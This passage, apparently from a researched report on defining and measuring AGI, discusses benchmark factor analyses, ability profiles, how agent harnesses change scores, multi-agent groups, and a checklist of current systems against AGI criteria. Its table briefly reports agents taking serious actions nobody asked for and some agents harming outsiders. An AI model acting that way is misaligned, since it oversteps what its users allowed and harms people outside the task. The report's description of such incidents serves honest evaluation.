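In 2024, Ilić and Gignac analyzed a much larger set of models. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), they found a general factor that affected every test and a narrower one for knowledge, reading and writing. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and Zhu's *One Capability or Many* (2026) each found a single factor in scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models.

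| Study | Models | Tests | Factors | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues, 2023 | 29 | 27 | Three | 82% by all three, 33% by the largest |
| Ilić and Gignac, 2024 | 591 | 12 | One general, one narrower | 65.6% by the general factor |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, 2026 | 156 | 10 | One | 75% |
| Zhu, 2026 | 96 | 12 | One | 79.4% by the first principal component |

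Zhu's 96 "models" include some models more than once, with different settings for how long they reason. The number of factors also depends on the analyst's rule for when to stop looking for more. Zhu cites another 2026 study, by Maimon and colleagues, that used different rules and found eight factors in the scores of 60 models.

A principal component is a weighted combination of scores that captures as much of their variation as possible. Ruan and colleagues used principal components to forecast benchmark scores in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024). The first component was close to an average of all the benchmarks, the second emphasized mathematics and coding, and the third mainly reflected programming. Within each model family, the components rose linearly with the logarithm of training computation, so researchers could estimate how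 a larger model from the same family would score on a benchmark they had already analyzed. The method wasn't designed to predict success on an individual task of a new kind.

### One number per model

Epoch AI has since put models on a single scale. Models are often tested on different benchmarks, but if two models share a benchmark, their results on it can link the other benchmarks each was tested on. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes how Epoch AI uses these overlaps to estimate each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together. According to Zhu, the study covered 179 models and 38 benchmarks. The estimated abilities rose linearly over time, although the calculation didn't include release dates.

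The Epoch Capabilities Index applies the same approach to tests of coding, mathematics, knowledge, writing and work as an agent. As *Frontier Lag* (2026) explains, the index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and scores every other model relative to them.

Other single scales rank models similarly. *Messier* (2026) fitted the formula above to results from agent tasks, and its ranking of 74 models had a rank correlation of 0.84 with Epoch AI's. *FrontierCS 2* (2026) adapted Epoch AI's method to computer science research tasks, and the resulting index ordered agents almost exactly as their simple pass rates did.

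This agreement makes the indices useful for tracking progress, but it doesn't show that one number is enough, because all of them are built on the assumption of a single scale. Almost any sensible average will put models ranging from weak old ones to strong new ones in roughly the same order, even if models of similar strength have quite different weaknesses.

### A direct test of one score against several

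Zhu tested the assumption on twelve benchmarks, four of which, including GDPval, imitate paid work or the use of tools over many steps. If economic tasks needed a distinct ability, these four should have formed a separate factor, but they didn't.

Zhu then hid one benchmark at a time and predicted the models' scores on it from the other eleven. Three factors predicted the economic benchmarks better than one, reducing the mean squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055). Zhu had rescaled every benchmark to a variance of 1, so the improvement is less than 4% of the variation among models. Three factors did better with linear methods, which gave the most accurate predictions, but one factor did better with methods based on decision trees.

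This modestly supports profiles, but the test was fairly easy because Zhu made each prediction from eleven benchmarks that included the other three economic ones. Hiding all four at once would have tested whether scores on academic questions predict performance on paid work.

In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) used results from more than 4,000 models to predict success on individual questions. They measured the predictions by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen failure. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. On held-out results, a general factor alone reached 0.90, and adding a separate factor for each benchmark raised this to 0.95. The added factors represent benchmarks rather than abilities, so they may partly reflect the format of each test.

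### Why scores can rise together without a single ability

Among children aged five to fifteen, those with bigger feet usually read better, because feet grow and reading improves with age. Similarly, larger training runs and the better data and methods behind newer models can raise scores on many tests at once, so a correlation between those scores doesn't mean that one ability controls them.

Release date alone accounted for about half the variation in Zhu's main factor. When Zhu removed the trend over time, that factor's share of the variance the tests shared fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. Zhu also reports that *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* adjusted an older set of scores for model size, which lowered the average correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48. Much of the overlap remained after each adjustment, so neither release date nor size explains all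 of it.

The choice of models matters too. Hardy and colleagues point out that many entries on the leaderboard they studied were modified copies of a few base models. Thousands of such entries provide much less independent evidence than thousands of separately trained models, and the base models with the most copies can dominate the result.

Overlapping tests can also create a general factor where no general ability exists. Suppose that five abilities are completely unrelated across models, and that each of five benchmarks depends equally on four of them, with a different one left out each time. Any two benchmarks then have three abilities in common, so their scores have a correlation of 3/4. The first principal component accounts for

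(1 + 4 × 0.75) / 5 = 80%

of the variance. That is almost the same as Zhu's 79.4%, although this imaginary example has five separate abilities and no general one.

A single score could still predict performance well in this example if new tasks used the same mixture of abilities, but it would fail on a task that depended on just one of them. The size of the first factor is therefore not enough to show whether a single score will predict performance on new tasks. Testing predictions on tasks with unusual demands gives better evidence.

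### Rating tasks by the abilities they demand

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) starts from the tasks instead of from correlations between models. It defines 18 scales for rating what a question demands. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning and attention, five cover fields of knowledge, and the other two measure how unusual the question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it.

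Each scale runs from 0, for a question that doesn't need the ability, to "5+". A guide describes every level and gives three example questions. In a classic puzzle, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. Working out where Sally will look for it might be level 4 for understanding other minds but level 0 for working with quantities.

Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on every scale. To check the ratings, five people rated a sample and agreed on a level for each question. GPT-4o's ratings were close to theirs, averaging 0.86 on an index of agreement where 0.7 is usually considered good. The ratings also confirmed that benchmarks overlap. For example, a civil service exam meant to test logical reasoning also made considerable demands on most of the other abilities.

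To measure one of a model's abilities, the researchers keep only the questions on which no other demand has a higher rating. They fit a falling S-shaped curve to the model's success rate at each level, and the model's ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%. For knowledge of natural science, Meta's Llama-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3, based on 3,785 questions.

The model answered 62% of those questions correctly, but that percentage depends on how many hard questions the set contains. Adding hundreds of copies of the level-5 questions would lower the percentage to below 40%, while the measured ability would stay at 4.3. Unlike a result from factor analysis, the measured ability also doesn't depend on which other models were tested.

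### One prediction with numbers

In the version that appeared in the journal *Nature*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) include a formula for comparing abilities with demands. For each scale *i*, it turns the model's ability *a<sub>i</sub>* and the task's demand *d<sub>i</sub>* into a chance of success:

*p<sub>i</sub>* = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−(*a<sub>i</sub>* − *d<sub>i</sub>*)</sup>)

It then combines these chances into one prediction. One option is their geometric mean.

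Suppose there are only four scales, and a model faces a logic puzzle and a repair like the one in Django. The levels for the model and the puzzle come from an example by Zhou and colleagues, but the ability names and the levels for the repair are invented.

| Ability | Model's level | Puzzle's demand | Chance | Repair's demand | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding other minds | 1 | 0 | 73% | 0 | 73% |
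| Logical reasoning | 2 | 4 | 12% | 1 | 73% |
| Knowledge of computer science | 4 | 1 | 95% | 3 | 73% |
| Attention | 2 | 0 | 88% | 1 | 73% |
| **Average level, or combined chance** | **2.25** | **1.25** | **52%** | **1.25** | **73%** |

The averages alone, 2.25 for the model and 1.25 for each task, would predict a 73% chance of success on each task. The profile distinguishes between the tasks and shows that logical reasoning would be the likely cause of a failure on the puzzle.

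But the predicted 52% is probably too high, because the puzzle requires far more logical reasoning than the model has, and the model's knowledge of computer science can't make up for that. The formula also lowers both predictions because the model is bad at understanding other minds, which neither task requires. The formula is better at ranking tasks than at giving exact probabilities. With the geometric mean and all 18 scales, its predicted success rates were off by about 20 percentage points on average.

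### How well the ratings predict

Zhou and colleagues got better results by training a separate statistical predictor for each of 15 models. Each predictor learned from its model's past successes and failures which demands mattered most. It also used a nineteenth rating, for how hard it was to guess the answer. The researchers tested the predictors on new questions from familiar tasks, then on whole tasks and whole benchmarks left out of training. For comparison, they trained other predictors on fewer ratings, including one that used only GPT-4o's rating of each question's overall difficulty.

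| Ratings used | AUC, familiar tasks | AUC, new tasks | AUC, new benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| The six most useful | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Only unusualness, length and guessability | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Only overall difficulty | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

On familiar tasks, the full set of ratings predicted results clearly better than a single difficulty rating did. This is the best evidence so far for the profile hypothesis. On new benchmarks, the full set also predicted results better than a language model trained to predict success from the question text, which reached 0.69.

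The advantage over a single rating was only about half as large on new benchmarks, the test of the three most like giving an AI unfamiliar work. The advantage also varied by model. For GPT-4o, the AUC on new benchmarks was 0.83 with all the ratings and about 0.73 with difficulty alone. For two of the models trained to reason before answering, difficulty alone predicted performance slightly better. Zhou and colleagues think the battery had too few very hard questions to reveal where strong models fail. That is plausible, but it leaves the evidence weakest for the kind of model that now leads the field.

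These predictors also don't use the ability profiles. They show that a task's demands help to predict whether a model will succeed, but not that the model's measured levels of reasoning or attention are enough to predict it. The formula in the worked example tests more directly whether those levels are enough. Its best version reached an average AUC of only 0.76 on the existing questions, close to the 0.73 for difficulty alone, although the comparison puts the formula at a slight disadvantage because it needs no training on past successes.

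Microsoft's article about the research, *ADeLe*, reports "~88% accuracy" for models such as GPT-4o. This appears to be the AUC of 0.88 for GPT-4o on familiar tasks, which doesn't mean that 88% of the predictions were correct.

### Weaknesses that tests don't reach

A weak ability lowers performance only on tasks that need it. Benchmarks of separate questions don't test long-term memory, so two models could have identical scores on all of them even if only one could remember yesterday's work. Neither a single score nor a factor analysis of those benchmarks would show the difference.

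Existing data cover some abilities poorly. Most of the questions that Zhou and colleagues collected didn't require understanding other minds or physical space, and only about 300 were suitable for measuring understanding of other minds. Zhu left the one benchmark with images out of the main analysis because too few models had scores on it. The strong general factor in such studies therefore describes performance on mostly text-based tests, and a model that can't process images could score the same on it as one with excellent vision.

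Ability profiles should be most useful for tasks that differ from existing benchmarks, but only if the profile includes the ability a system lacks and evaluators recognize that the task requires it. This is a good reason to keep an ability such as long-term memory in the profile even when it doesn't improve current predictions.

### An experiment that would decide

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind acknowledge that researchers still have to show that the ten faculties in their framework predict performance on real work. They expect that a system that can't plan will struggle with long tasks, and that one with little social understanding will do badly in complex dealings with people. They recommend testing a system on the actual work before using it, however well it scores on the faculties.

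A fair experiment would begin with models from different developers released at about the same time. It should include pairs with nearly equal overall scores but different profiles, such as one with better vision and one with better memory. Researchers would calculate both the profile and the overall score from the same ability tests, so that both predictions were based on the same test results.

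The tasks could come from GDPval and the private projects of the Remote Labor Index, with some longer jobs that depend on memory. Before any model attempted them, raters would record each task's separate demands and its overall difficulty. The researchers would then publish two predictions of each model's chance of success on each task, one based on the profile and one on the single score. They would develop their prediction methods on some kinds of work and test them on others.

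They could penalize each prediction by the square of the difference between the predicted chance of success and the result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. If the model in the worked example failed the logic puzzle, the penalty would be 0.53 for the single score's prediction of 73% and 0.27 for the profile's prediction of 52%. If it succeeded, the penalties would be 0.07 and 0.23. The approach with the lower average penalty over hundreds of attempts would be the better predictor.

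A second stage would deliberately change one ability. For example, researchers could give half of the agents a long-term memory store and change nothing else. The profile hypothesis predicts that those agents would improve mainly on projects that need such memory, while the single-score hypothesis predicts similar gains on all projects of similar difficulty. This stage would test whether the ability causes success, which correlations between benchmarks can't show.

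In 2025 this experiment would have been hard to run with freelance projects, because GPT-5 completed only about four of the 240, too few to show any pattern. At Claude Fable 5.2's rate of 41.3%, a model would complete about 99, which is enough to compare the predictions. If the profile predicted performance no better than the single score, developers could still use a list of abilities to look for faults, but they would have no reason to expect ten scores to predict a system's work better than one.

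## Whether tools, harnesses and other agents count as part of the intelligence

Anyone who tests an AI's memory or reasoning has to decide what counts as part of the AI. The agent that repairs Django could be the model alone, the model with a notebook, or the model with a notebook, a search engine and a second agent that checks the work. Each addition may raise the score even though the model is unchanged.

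### The case for testing the whole system

Burnell and colleagues have several reasons for testing the whole system instead of the model alone. Companies often keep the inner workings of their products secret, and the parts may be hard to separate even for someone who can see them. Another reason is that people use the whole system. If an assistant always comes with a search engine, testing its model without one is a poor guide to how the assistant will do in an office.

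Burnell and colleagues add that the human brain also consists of modules with different functions, and nobody tests a person's reasoning with their memory removed. This comparison works better for a permanent memory module than for a search engine, which is an outside source of information that the company could switch off at any time.

They also have doubts about testing the whole system. Doing so would make a model's intelligence depend on its harness, which is like concluding that people become more intelligent when they pick up a calculator. Tools can also change what a test measures. If a question about a historical event is meant to test memory, a system that looks up the answer shows only that it can search. Burnell and colleagues would settle such cases test by test.

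Giving the people in the human baseline the same tools makes the comparison fair, but the test still measures search rather than memory. It would be better to ask about something the web doesn't contain, such as what the user said last Tuesday, because any kind of memory could help with that but a search engine couldn't. Hendrycks and colleagues already use such questions, including one in which the user asks for the name of a person the AI "met" the day before.

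### When one ability stands in for another

Hendrycks and colleagues are more suspicious of workarounds in which a strong ability hides a weak one, which they call "capability contortions". Their main example is compensating for missing long-term memory by putting the whole codebase and all earlier conversations into the model's input every time. They object that this takes a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention, and fails on work that needs weeks of accumulated context.

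Some invented numbers show why. Suppose a project produces 10,000 tokens of notes and conversation a day, and the agent rereads all of them once a day. In 30 days it reads

10,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 30) = 4.65 million tokens,

which is 15.5 times as much text as the project has produced. By day 100 the history has reached a million tokens, and soon it no longer fits into a model that can take in a million at once. Vendors do charge less for text that the model has recently processed. The two vendors whose prices Liu and Han compared charged about 29% and 3% of the full price. A discount like that lowers the bill, but the bill still grows faster than the project.

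Their other example is a search tool that finds relevant documents and adds them to the model's input. In their view, this hides that the model can't reliably recall what it learned in training and has no memory that it updates from its own experience. Searching the user's private files helps, but the system is still fetching facts from a database.

Burnell and colleagues are more willing to accept a replacement. They would judge memory by how much a system remembers, how accurately and for how long, whatever the mechanism. But they also think an AI should keep learning new skills after training and retain them. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that long-term memory could be an added module that keeps adjusting the model's parameters. Both groups could therefore accept a separate part as memory, but they disagree about whether today's replacements fully substitute for it.

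A tester could check whether an agent remembers a fact between sessions. On Monday, a user tells the agent that this project's tests need a particular database. On Friday, in a new session, the user assigns a repair that depends on this fact but doesn't mention it. The agent passes if it uses the right database without a reminder. The tester also asks about the database right after the Monday conversation, to distinguish an agent that never learned the fact from one that learned it and then forgot.

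The tester then repeats the exercise after months of other work and records how much time and computation the agent uses. If both have grown in proportion to the length of the agent's history, it is probably rereading that history. The tester should also check whether the agent has improved at the kinds of repair it has done often, including on new cases that its notes don't describe.

A notebook that passed all of this should count as memory, because it would do everything people want memory to do. If it passes on Friday but fails after three months, or works only at a hundred times the original cost, it is a workaround with a known limit, and an ability profile should report that limit instead of a simple pass.

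The distinction matters because memory scores may depend on the harness more than most other scores do. *MedicalHarness* (2026) describes an experiment that ran five models in five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, three times for each combination. On the tool-use tasks, the variation between harnesses was 0.18 times the variation between models. On the memory tasks, it was 0.64 times, or 1.45 times when only the three main models were compared, which was the only case where the harness mattered more than the model.

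### Two models in two harnesses

To separate the contributions of the model and the harness, researchers have to vary both. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, based at Princeton University, is one example. Its first round covered nine models and nine benchmarks, with 21,730 attempts at a cost of about $40,000 (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*). In one of the benchmarks, CORE-Bench Hard, the agent receives the code and data behind a scientific paper and has to install the necessary software, run the code and answer questions about the results.

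The leaderboard's team had built a harness called CORE-Agent that worked with many companies' models. In December 2025, the researcher Nicholas Carlini showed them that Claude Opus 4.5 did far better in Anthropic's own harness, Claude Code. The table combines the figures on the leaderboard's *CORE-Agent* and *Claude Code* pages and converts percentages into tasks solved out of 45.

| | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Average |
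|---|---|---|---|
| **CORE-Agent** | 23 ($412) | 19 ($169) | 21 |
| **Claude Code** | 19 ($332) | 35 ($87) | 27 |
| **Average** | 21 | 27 | 24 |

Opus 4.5 solved six more tasks than Opus 4.1 on average, which is the model effect. Claude Code also has an average advantage of six tasks over CORE-Agent, which is the harness effect. But neither average describes what happened. Moving from CORE-Agent to Claude Code gained 16 tasks with Opus 4.5 and lost four with Opus 4.1. This difference is the interaction, the part of the result that belongs to a particular pairing. Each score is a sum:

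tasks solved = overall average + model effect + harness effect + interaction

The better model and the better harness each add three tasks to the overall average of 24, and the worse ones each subtract three. On that basis, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code would solve 24 + 3 + 3 = 30 tasks. It solved 35, so the pairing contributed the other five. The pairing of Opus 4.1 with CORE-Agent also adds five, giving 24 − 3 − 3 + 5 = 23. This interaction between model and harness is larger than the effect of either one alone, so which model is better at these tasks depends on the harness.

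These numbers come from one run per combination, and small changes in settings can affect the results. With a higher reasoning setting, Opus 4.1 solved only 19 tasks in CORE-Agent, so it no longer beat Opus 4.5 there. The effect of the harness would still depend on the model, because Claude Code would add 16 tasks with Opus 4.5 and none with Opus 4.1. The automatic grading also rejected some correct answers. According to the leaderboard's *CORE-Bench Hard* page, manual checking raised the score of Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 78% to 95.5%. The page gives no corrected scores for the other three combinations, so the table uses the automatic scores for all four.

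The leaderboard's team suggested two explanations in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work well in Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models but held back stronger ones. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports later results, on a corrected set of 39 tasks, that make the second explanation less likely. Of the harnesses tried, CORE-Agent was the best for the still newer Opus 4.6, which solved all 39 tasks in it and 36 in Claude Code, though its reasoning settings differed. CORE-Agent was the worst for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which solved only 20 tasks in it but 37 in OpenAI's own harness, Codex.

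### How much the harness matters

In most studies with a wide range of models, the model affects results more than the harness does. In the medical experiment, the model accounted for 58% of the variation in scores, the harness for 12%, their interaction for 12%, and differences between repeated runs for 18%. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) reports that, across many benchmarks, the range between models was 5.2 times the range between harnesses. On the hardest repairs in Liu and Han's study, changing the model altered the outcome of 26% of tasks, twice as many as changing the harness. The same model also tended to edit the same files, whichever harness it ran in.

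*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* reports the opposite. In tests of three models in three harnesses, the harness caused 7.8 times as much variance in scores as the model did, and changing the harness reversed the order of two models in six of nine comparisons. But the models were closely matched, with scores that differed by no more than five points within any one harness.

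The two kinds of result are compatible, because the model's share of the variation depends on which models researchers include. The model will matter a great deal in a study that compares a weak model with a strong one, but hardly at all in a study of three similar models. So no single percentage of an agent's success can be attributed to the harness. Buyers choosing among the best models are comparing similar ones, so the harness may deserve as much of their attention as the model.

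Some models depend on their harness much more than others. On *PolyWorkBench* (2026), a benchmark of long office-style tasks in several languages, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 92.3% of tasks in Claude Code but only 69.8% in Codex, while GLM-5.1's score varied by no more than one point across harnesses. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that changing the harness shifts results on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, and concludes that weaker models are especially sensitive to the choice of harness.

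The evidence for that conclusion is mixed. *Harness-Bench* (2026) compares ten models in seven harnesses on 274 tasks. Better models' results varied less between harnesses under a lenient pass mark (correlation −0.73), but not when only full marks counted (+0.16). Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 to 38 of Liu and Han's 45 hardest tasks in each of the three harnesses, but Opus 4.8's results in the office tasks show that a strong model can still be sensitive to the harness.

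Costs also vary between harnesses, and a higher cost doesn't always bring a better result. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Liu and Han paid 4.28 yuan per solved task in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode, with no detectable difference in how many tasks the model solved. In ARC Prize's tests, GPT-6 Astra scored higher on ARC-AGI-3 in the harness that cost over a quarter less.

Comparisons that change both the model and the harness can't show which one caused a difference in cost. Kapoor and colleagues cite a web-browsing benchmark on which GPT-5 in one harness cost $171 and Claude Sonnet 4 in another cost $1,577, with scores two points apart. They present this as an effect of the harness, but the price of the model may have contributed. Their finding that OpenAI's models did better in the first harness and Claude models did better in the second is stronger evidence that the pairing of model and harness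 matters.

### What a harness effect can consist of

Some harness effects have little to do with intelligence. For example, Qwen3.8-27B did worse in OpenCode than in Liu and Han's other two harnesses, probably because OpenCode doesn't prompt a model to continue when a response hits the length limit. This happened in 34 attempts, 33 of which failed.

A harness can also give a model the answers to a test. Kapoor and colleagues found that the instructions in one harness for a customer-service benchmark included examples from the benchmark, and they excluded that harness's results. Counting the instructions as part of the system would not justify those scores, because the answers would be useless to a customer with a different problem.

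Other effects change which abilities the system uses. Nadgir and colleagues found that Opus 4.5 solved 32 of the 39 tasks in each of two harnesses, CORE-Agent and OpenCode, but the outcomes differed on 12 tasks. The methods differed even more between CORE-Agent, where the model got its answer by looking at a picture of a graph 62% of the time, and Claude Code, where it did so only 3% of the time. The same questions therefore tested vision far more often in CORE-Agent than in Claude Code.

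This is a more serious problem for ability-based definitions than a score gap of a few points. Someone who knew only the scores might credit Opus 4.5 with the same abilities in both harnesses, or attribute a vision failure to poor reasoning. To know which ability a result measures, testers have to read the agent's logs or use tasks that can be solved in only one way.

### Choosing what to rank

Epoch AI recommends using a standard harness to compare models, and leading products such as Claude Code to find out how much AI can do. A harness adapted to each model may bring out the model's best performance, but it can also become tailored to the test. A standard harness avoids this, though it may suit one model better than another, as CORE-Agent did.

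Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, calculated how well the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's rankings would hold up under new conditions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the reliability of rankings of complete systems was 0.94 to 0.99 on all nine benchmarks, while that of rankings of models alone ranged from 0.15 to 0.84. The leaderboard was therefore a good basis for choosing a complete system, but often a poor one for choosing a model to use in a different harness.

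Adding tasks wouldn't solve this. Even with unlimited tasks, the reliability of a ranking of models can't exceed

*V*<sub>model</sub> / (*V*<sub>model</sub> + *V*<sub>pairing</sub> / *n*)

where *V*<sub>model</sub> is the variance due to lasting differences between models, *V*<sub>pairing</sub> is the variance due to particular pairings of model and harness, and *n* is the number of harnesses. If the two variances are equal, the limit is 0.5 with one harness and 0.8 with four. On the nine real benchmarks, unlimited tasks would have raised reliability by less than 0.1. These estimates are rough, because each benchmark had only two or three harnesses.

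Even a test of "the model alone" depends partly on how the model is run. Epoch AI ran the same open models through different hosting companies and got different scores, because some companies cut responses short or returned errors. The developer MiniMax reported that its model's score on a customer-service benchmark differed by 23 percentage points between two ways of connecting to the model. A claim that a model has reached AGI should therefore hold in several harnesses and with more than one host, while a claim about a product only has to hold for the product as people use it.

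### Groups of agents

If a search tool can be part of an AI system, so can another AI. Tomašev and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distributional AGI Safety* that we should take seriously the hypothesis that general intelligence will first appear in a group of narrower agents that have complementary skills but are not AGIs individually. For example, one agent might write code, another interpret drawings and a third check contracts, while a coordinator assigns each job to the agent suited to it.

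A group of this kind gains from having different members only if it can tell which one to trust. The results of Nadgir and colleagues give an idea of the size of that gain, if one model in three harnesses stands in for three agents. Opus 4.5 solved 35 of the 39 tasks in Claude Code and 32 in each of the other two harnesses, and it solved each task in at least one harness. A coordinator that always chose the right harness would therefore solve all 39, six more than the average of 33 for one that chose at random. Some of this gain is luck, since three runs in the same harness would probably also solve more tasks between them than one run does.

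Nadgir and colleagues also let GPT-5.4 call on helper agents in Codex, and varied how many could work at once.

| Maximum number of helpers | Main tasks solved (of 39) | Tasks with a different mix of fields (of 19) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37 | 17 |
| 1 | 37 | 18 |
| 3 | 38 | 17 |
| 6 | 36 | 16 |
| 9 | 38 | 16 |

The helpers made no clear difference, since chance could easily produce gains and losses this small. This is only weak evidence against the hypothesis, because GPT-5.4 had little room to improve on these tasks and there is no sign that the helpers had skills it lacked. A better test would use jobs that no single member can do. The later Remote Labor Index tests included a critic agent, but the testers introduced it along with other improvements to the harness, so the results don't show whether the critic itself helped.

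A group can also include people. In a randomized experiment, Nadgir and colleagues had five researchers reproduce results from 20 papers, sometimes with an agent and sometimes without. Sessions without the agent took 2.11 times as long. In 19 of the 25 joint sessions, the agent did all the work once the researcher had set it up. In the other six, the researcher clarified the task or redirected the agent. Those six results came from a person and an AI working together, so counting them as the agent's own would exaggerate what it can do. The same reasoning applies to an agent that succeeds only because a more capable agent helps it.

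### What the definitions imply for a group

A group qualifies most easily under definitions based on outward performance. Legg and Hutter's formula would give a single score to a group that acts and receives rewards through one shared channel. Morris and colleagues also ignore internal processes, so a group that passed most cognitive tasks could reach the same level of AGI as a single model. OpenAI's charter is the broadest of these definitions, since its plural "systems" could include programs that never communicate.

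Ability-based definitions can also apply to a group, but their tests may be too easy for it. If the coordinator sends every vision question to the agent best at vision and every memory question to the one best at memory, the group will get its best member's score on each ability. Ten specialists could score 100% on Hendrycks and colleagues' list without working together. They might still fail to repair Django from a screenshot if the agent that saw the error couldn't describe it to the one that wrote the code. A fair test of a group would therefore need tasks in which one member has information that another needs.

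The three-part framework doesn't make clear whether other agents count as part of the intelligence. Feng and colleagues place them outside the AI, which connects to them through an interface. This suggests that each agent in a team should be judged separately. But their example of the highest level is an assistant that directs several less advanced ones, and they don't specify whether the AGI is that assistant or the whole team.

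Chollet's definition is the strictest, because it takes account of everything the members learned beforehand. Combining ten agents trained for ten kinds of work doesn't make an intelligent group, because their developers gave them those skills in advance. To count as intelligent, the group would have to learn an eleventh kind of work efficiently. If the developers respond to each failure by adding another specialist, the new skill is largely the developers' achievement, but if the group identifies what it lacks and trains or finds the missing member by itself, that is much closer to learning.

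## Whether current AI systems meet the definitions

In 2024, Feng and colleagues gave GPT-4 as an example of Level 1, the lowest of their three levels of AGI. The strongest systems of late 2026 can do far more, and the framework's 17 criteria can be used to check how much more. The best results come from different systems: unreleased Anthropic and OpenAI models in mathematics, OpenAI's GPT-6 models in unfamiliar games, and Claude Fable 5.2 in freelance work. Using the best result for each criterion may therefore overstate what any single model can do.

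In the table, "partly met" means systems satisfy the criterion only under some conditions. "Too vague" means the criterion doesn't specify what result would satisfy it.

| Level | Criterion | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Surpasses people in specific domains | Met | AI has proved theorems that defeated mathematicians for generations |
| 1 | Stable, fast service for many users | Partly met | Delays and faults still lower quality |
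| 1 | Follows instructions accurately | Partly met | Agents have taken serious actions that nobody asked for |
| 2 | Surpasses people in real-world scenarios | Partly met | The best model completes 41.3% of freelance projects |
| 2 | Adapts to new situations with minimal human help | Partly met | Models learn new games quickly but don't retain the skill |
| 2 | Generalizes knowledge across domains | Partly met | This is clear within mathematics, less so beyond it |
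| 2 | Collaborates smoothly with people and other AI | Partly met | Joint work succeeds, but the results can be unreadable |
| 2 | Learns to create new tools by itself | Partly met | Agents write new programs but rely on a harness to keep them |
| 2 | Efficient use of data, power and computing | Too vague | There is no standard of comparison |
| 2 | Follows a given user's preferences accurately | Too vague | It is unclear which preferences count, or for how long |
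| 3 | Evolves by itself without human intervention | Unmet | People still direct AI research |
| 3 | Shows creativity and innovation | Met | AI has contributed new ideas in mathematics |
| 3 | Makes complex decisions | Met | AI can choose the method once it has a goal |
| 3 | Keeps improving through self-learning | Unmet | Using a model doesn't make it more skilled |
| 3 | Shows empathy and social intelligence | Too vague | Sounding empathetic may or may not be enough |
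| 3 | Automatic learning, adjustment, collaboration and deployment | Partly met | AI does much of the work, but not all of it automatically |
| 3 | Aligns strongly with the values of users and society | Unmet | Some agents have harmed outsiders |

### New mathematics as evidence of creativity

On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns where a certain function equals zero, which helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. According to Aaronson (2026), *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the proof is 17.4 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several proof-checking programs, according to Understanding AI's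 *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

In March, the mathematician Terence Tao had said that proving the hypothesis would probably take a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of the work at length. According to that account, Alpöge had the plan of combining two ideas that worked together in a simpler setting, and found the matching situation for the real problem. Claude then "far outpaced" Alpöge near the end. The argument links many copies of an operation called a theta lift into a chain. For a sum of length *X* used to count primes, Claude proposed a chain of length √*X*, which Alpöge expected to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

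The results that OpenAI released on October 6 involved less human help. *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes how the company gave one unreleased model about 4,000 open problems, mostly with a single prompt. The model solved 372 of them, or about 9%. *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that each solution took, on average, as much computing as about three hours of reasoning with OpenAI's public models. OpenAI didn't say which problems the model failed to solve, so outsiders can't tell what kind of mathematics is hard for it.

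Some mathematicians object that such proofs add little understanding. Alpöge called his attempt at a readable version of the Riemann proof, which ran to more than 250,000 pages, an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. This is a fair complaint about the explanation, but an unreadable proof can still be original. Mathematicians won't know how much of the proof's length consists of new ideas until they have understood it.

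The criterion requires only that a system show creativity and innovation, and these results meet it, at least in mathematics. They fall short of the standard of Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, who also expects AGI to ask the right questions. People still set the research agenda and supply the initial strategies, as VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) points out.

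The same limit applies to complex decision-making, which Feng and colleagues describe as weighing many factors to meet "predefined objectives". Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude can work out how to solve a loosely specified engineering problem but is still much worse than people at choosing which goals to pursue. This weakness doesn't count against Claude under the criterion, which assumes that the objectives are already set. Anthropic is describing its own product, though here it also admits a large gap.

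### Adaptation without lasting learning

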